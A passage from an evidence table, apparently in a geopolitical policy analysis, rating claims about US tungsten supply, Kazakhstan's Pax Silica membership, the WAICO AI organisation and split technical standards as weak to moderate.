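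| 5 | The United States would lose a future source of tungsten | A project still under study and without construction financing | Weak to moderate |
| 6 | Membership of Pax Silica would bring Kazakhstan much more investment | Forecasts by Alimzhanov and Madiyev | Weak |
| 7 | WAICO would lower the cost of adopting AI, or spread Chinese practice | Forecasts by Hao and Milev | Weak, because WAICO has little record |
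| 8 | The world would split into two incompatible sets of technical standards | Concern reported from Singapore and the failed WAPI precedent | Very weak |
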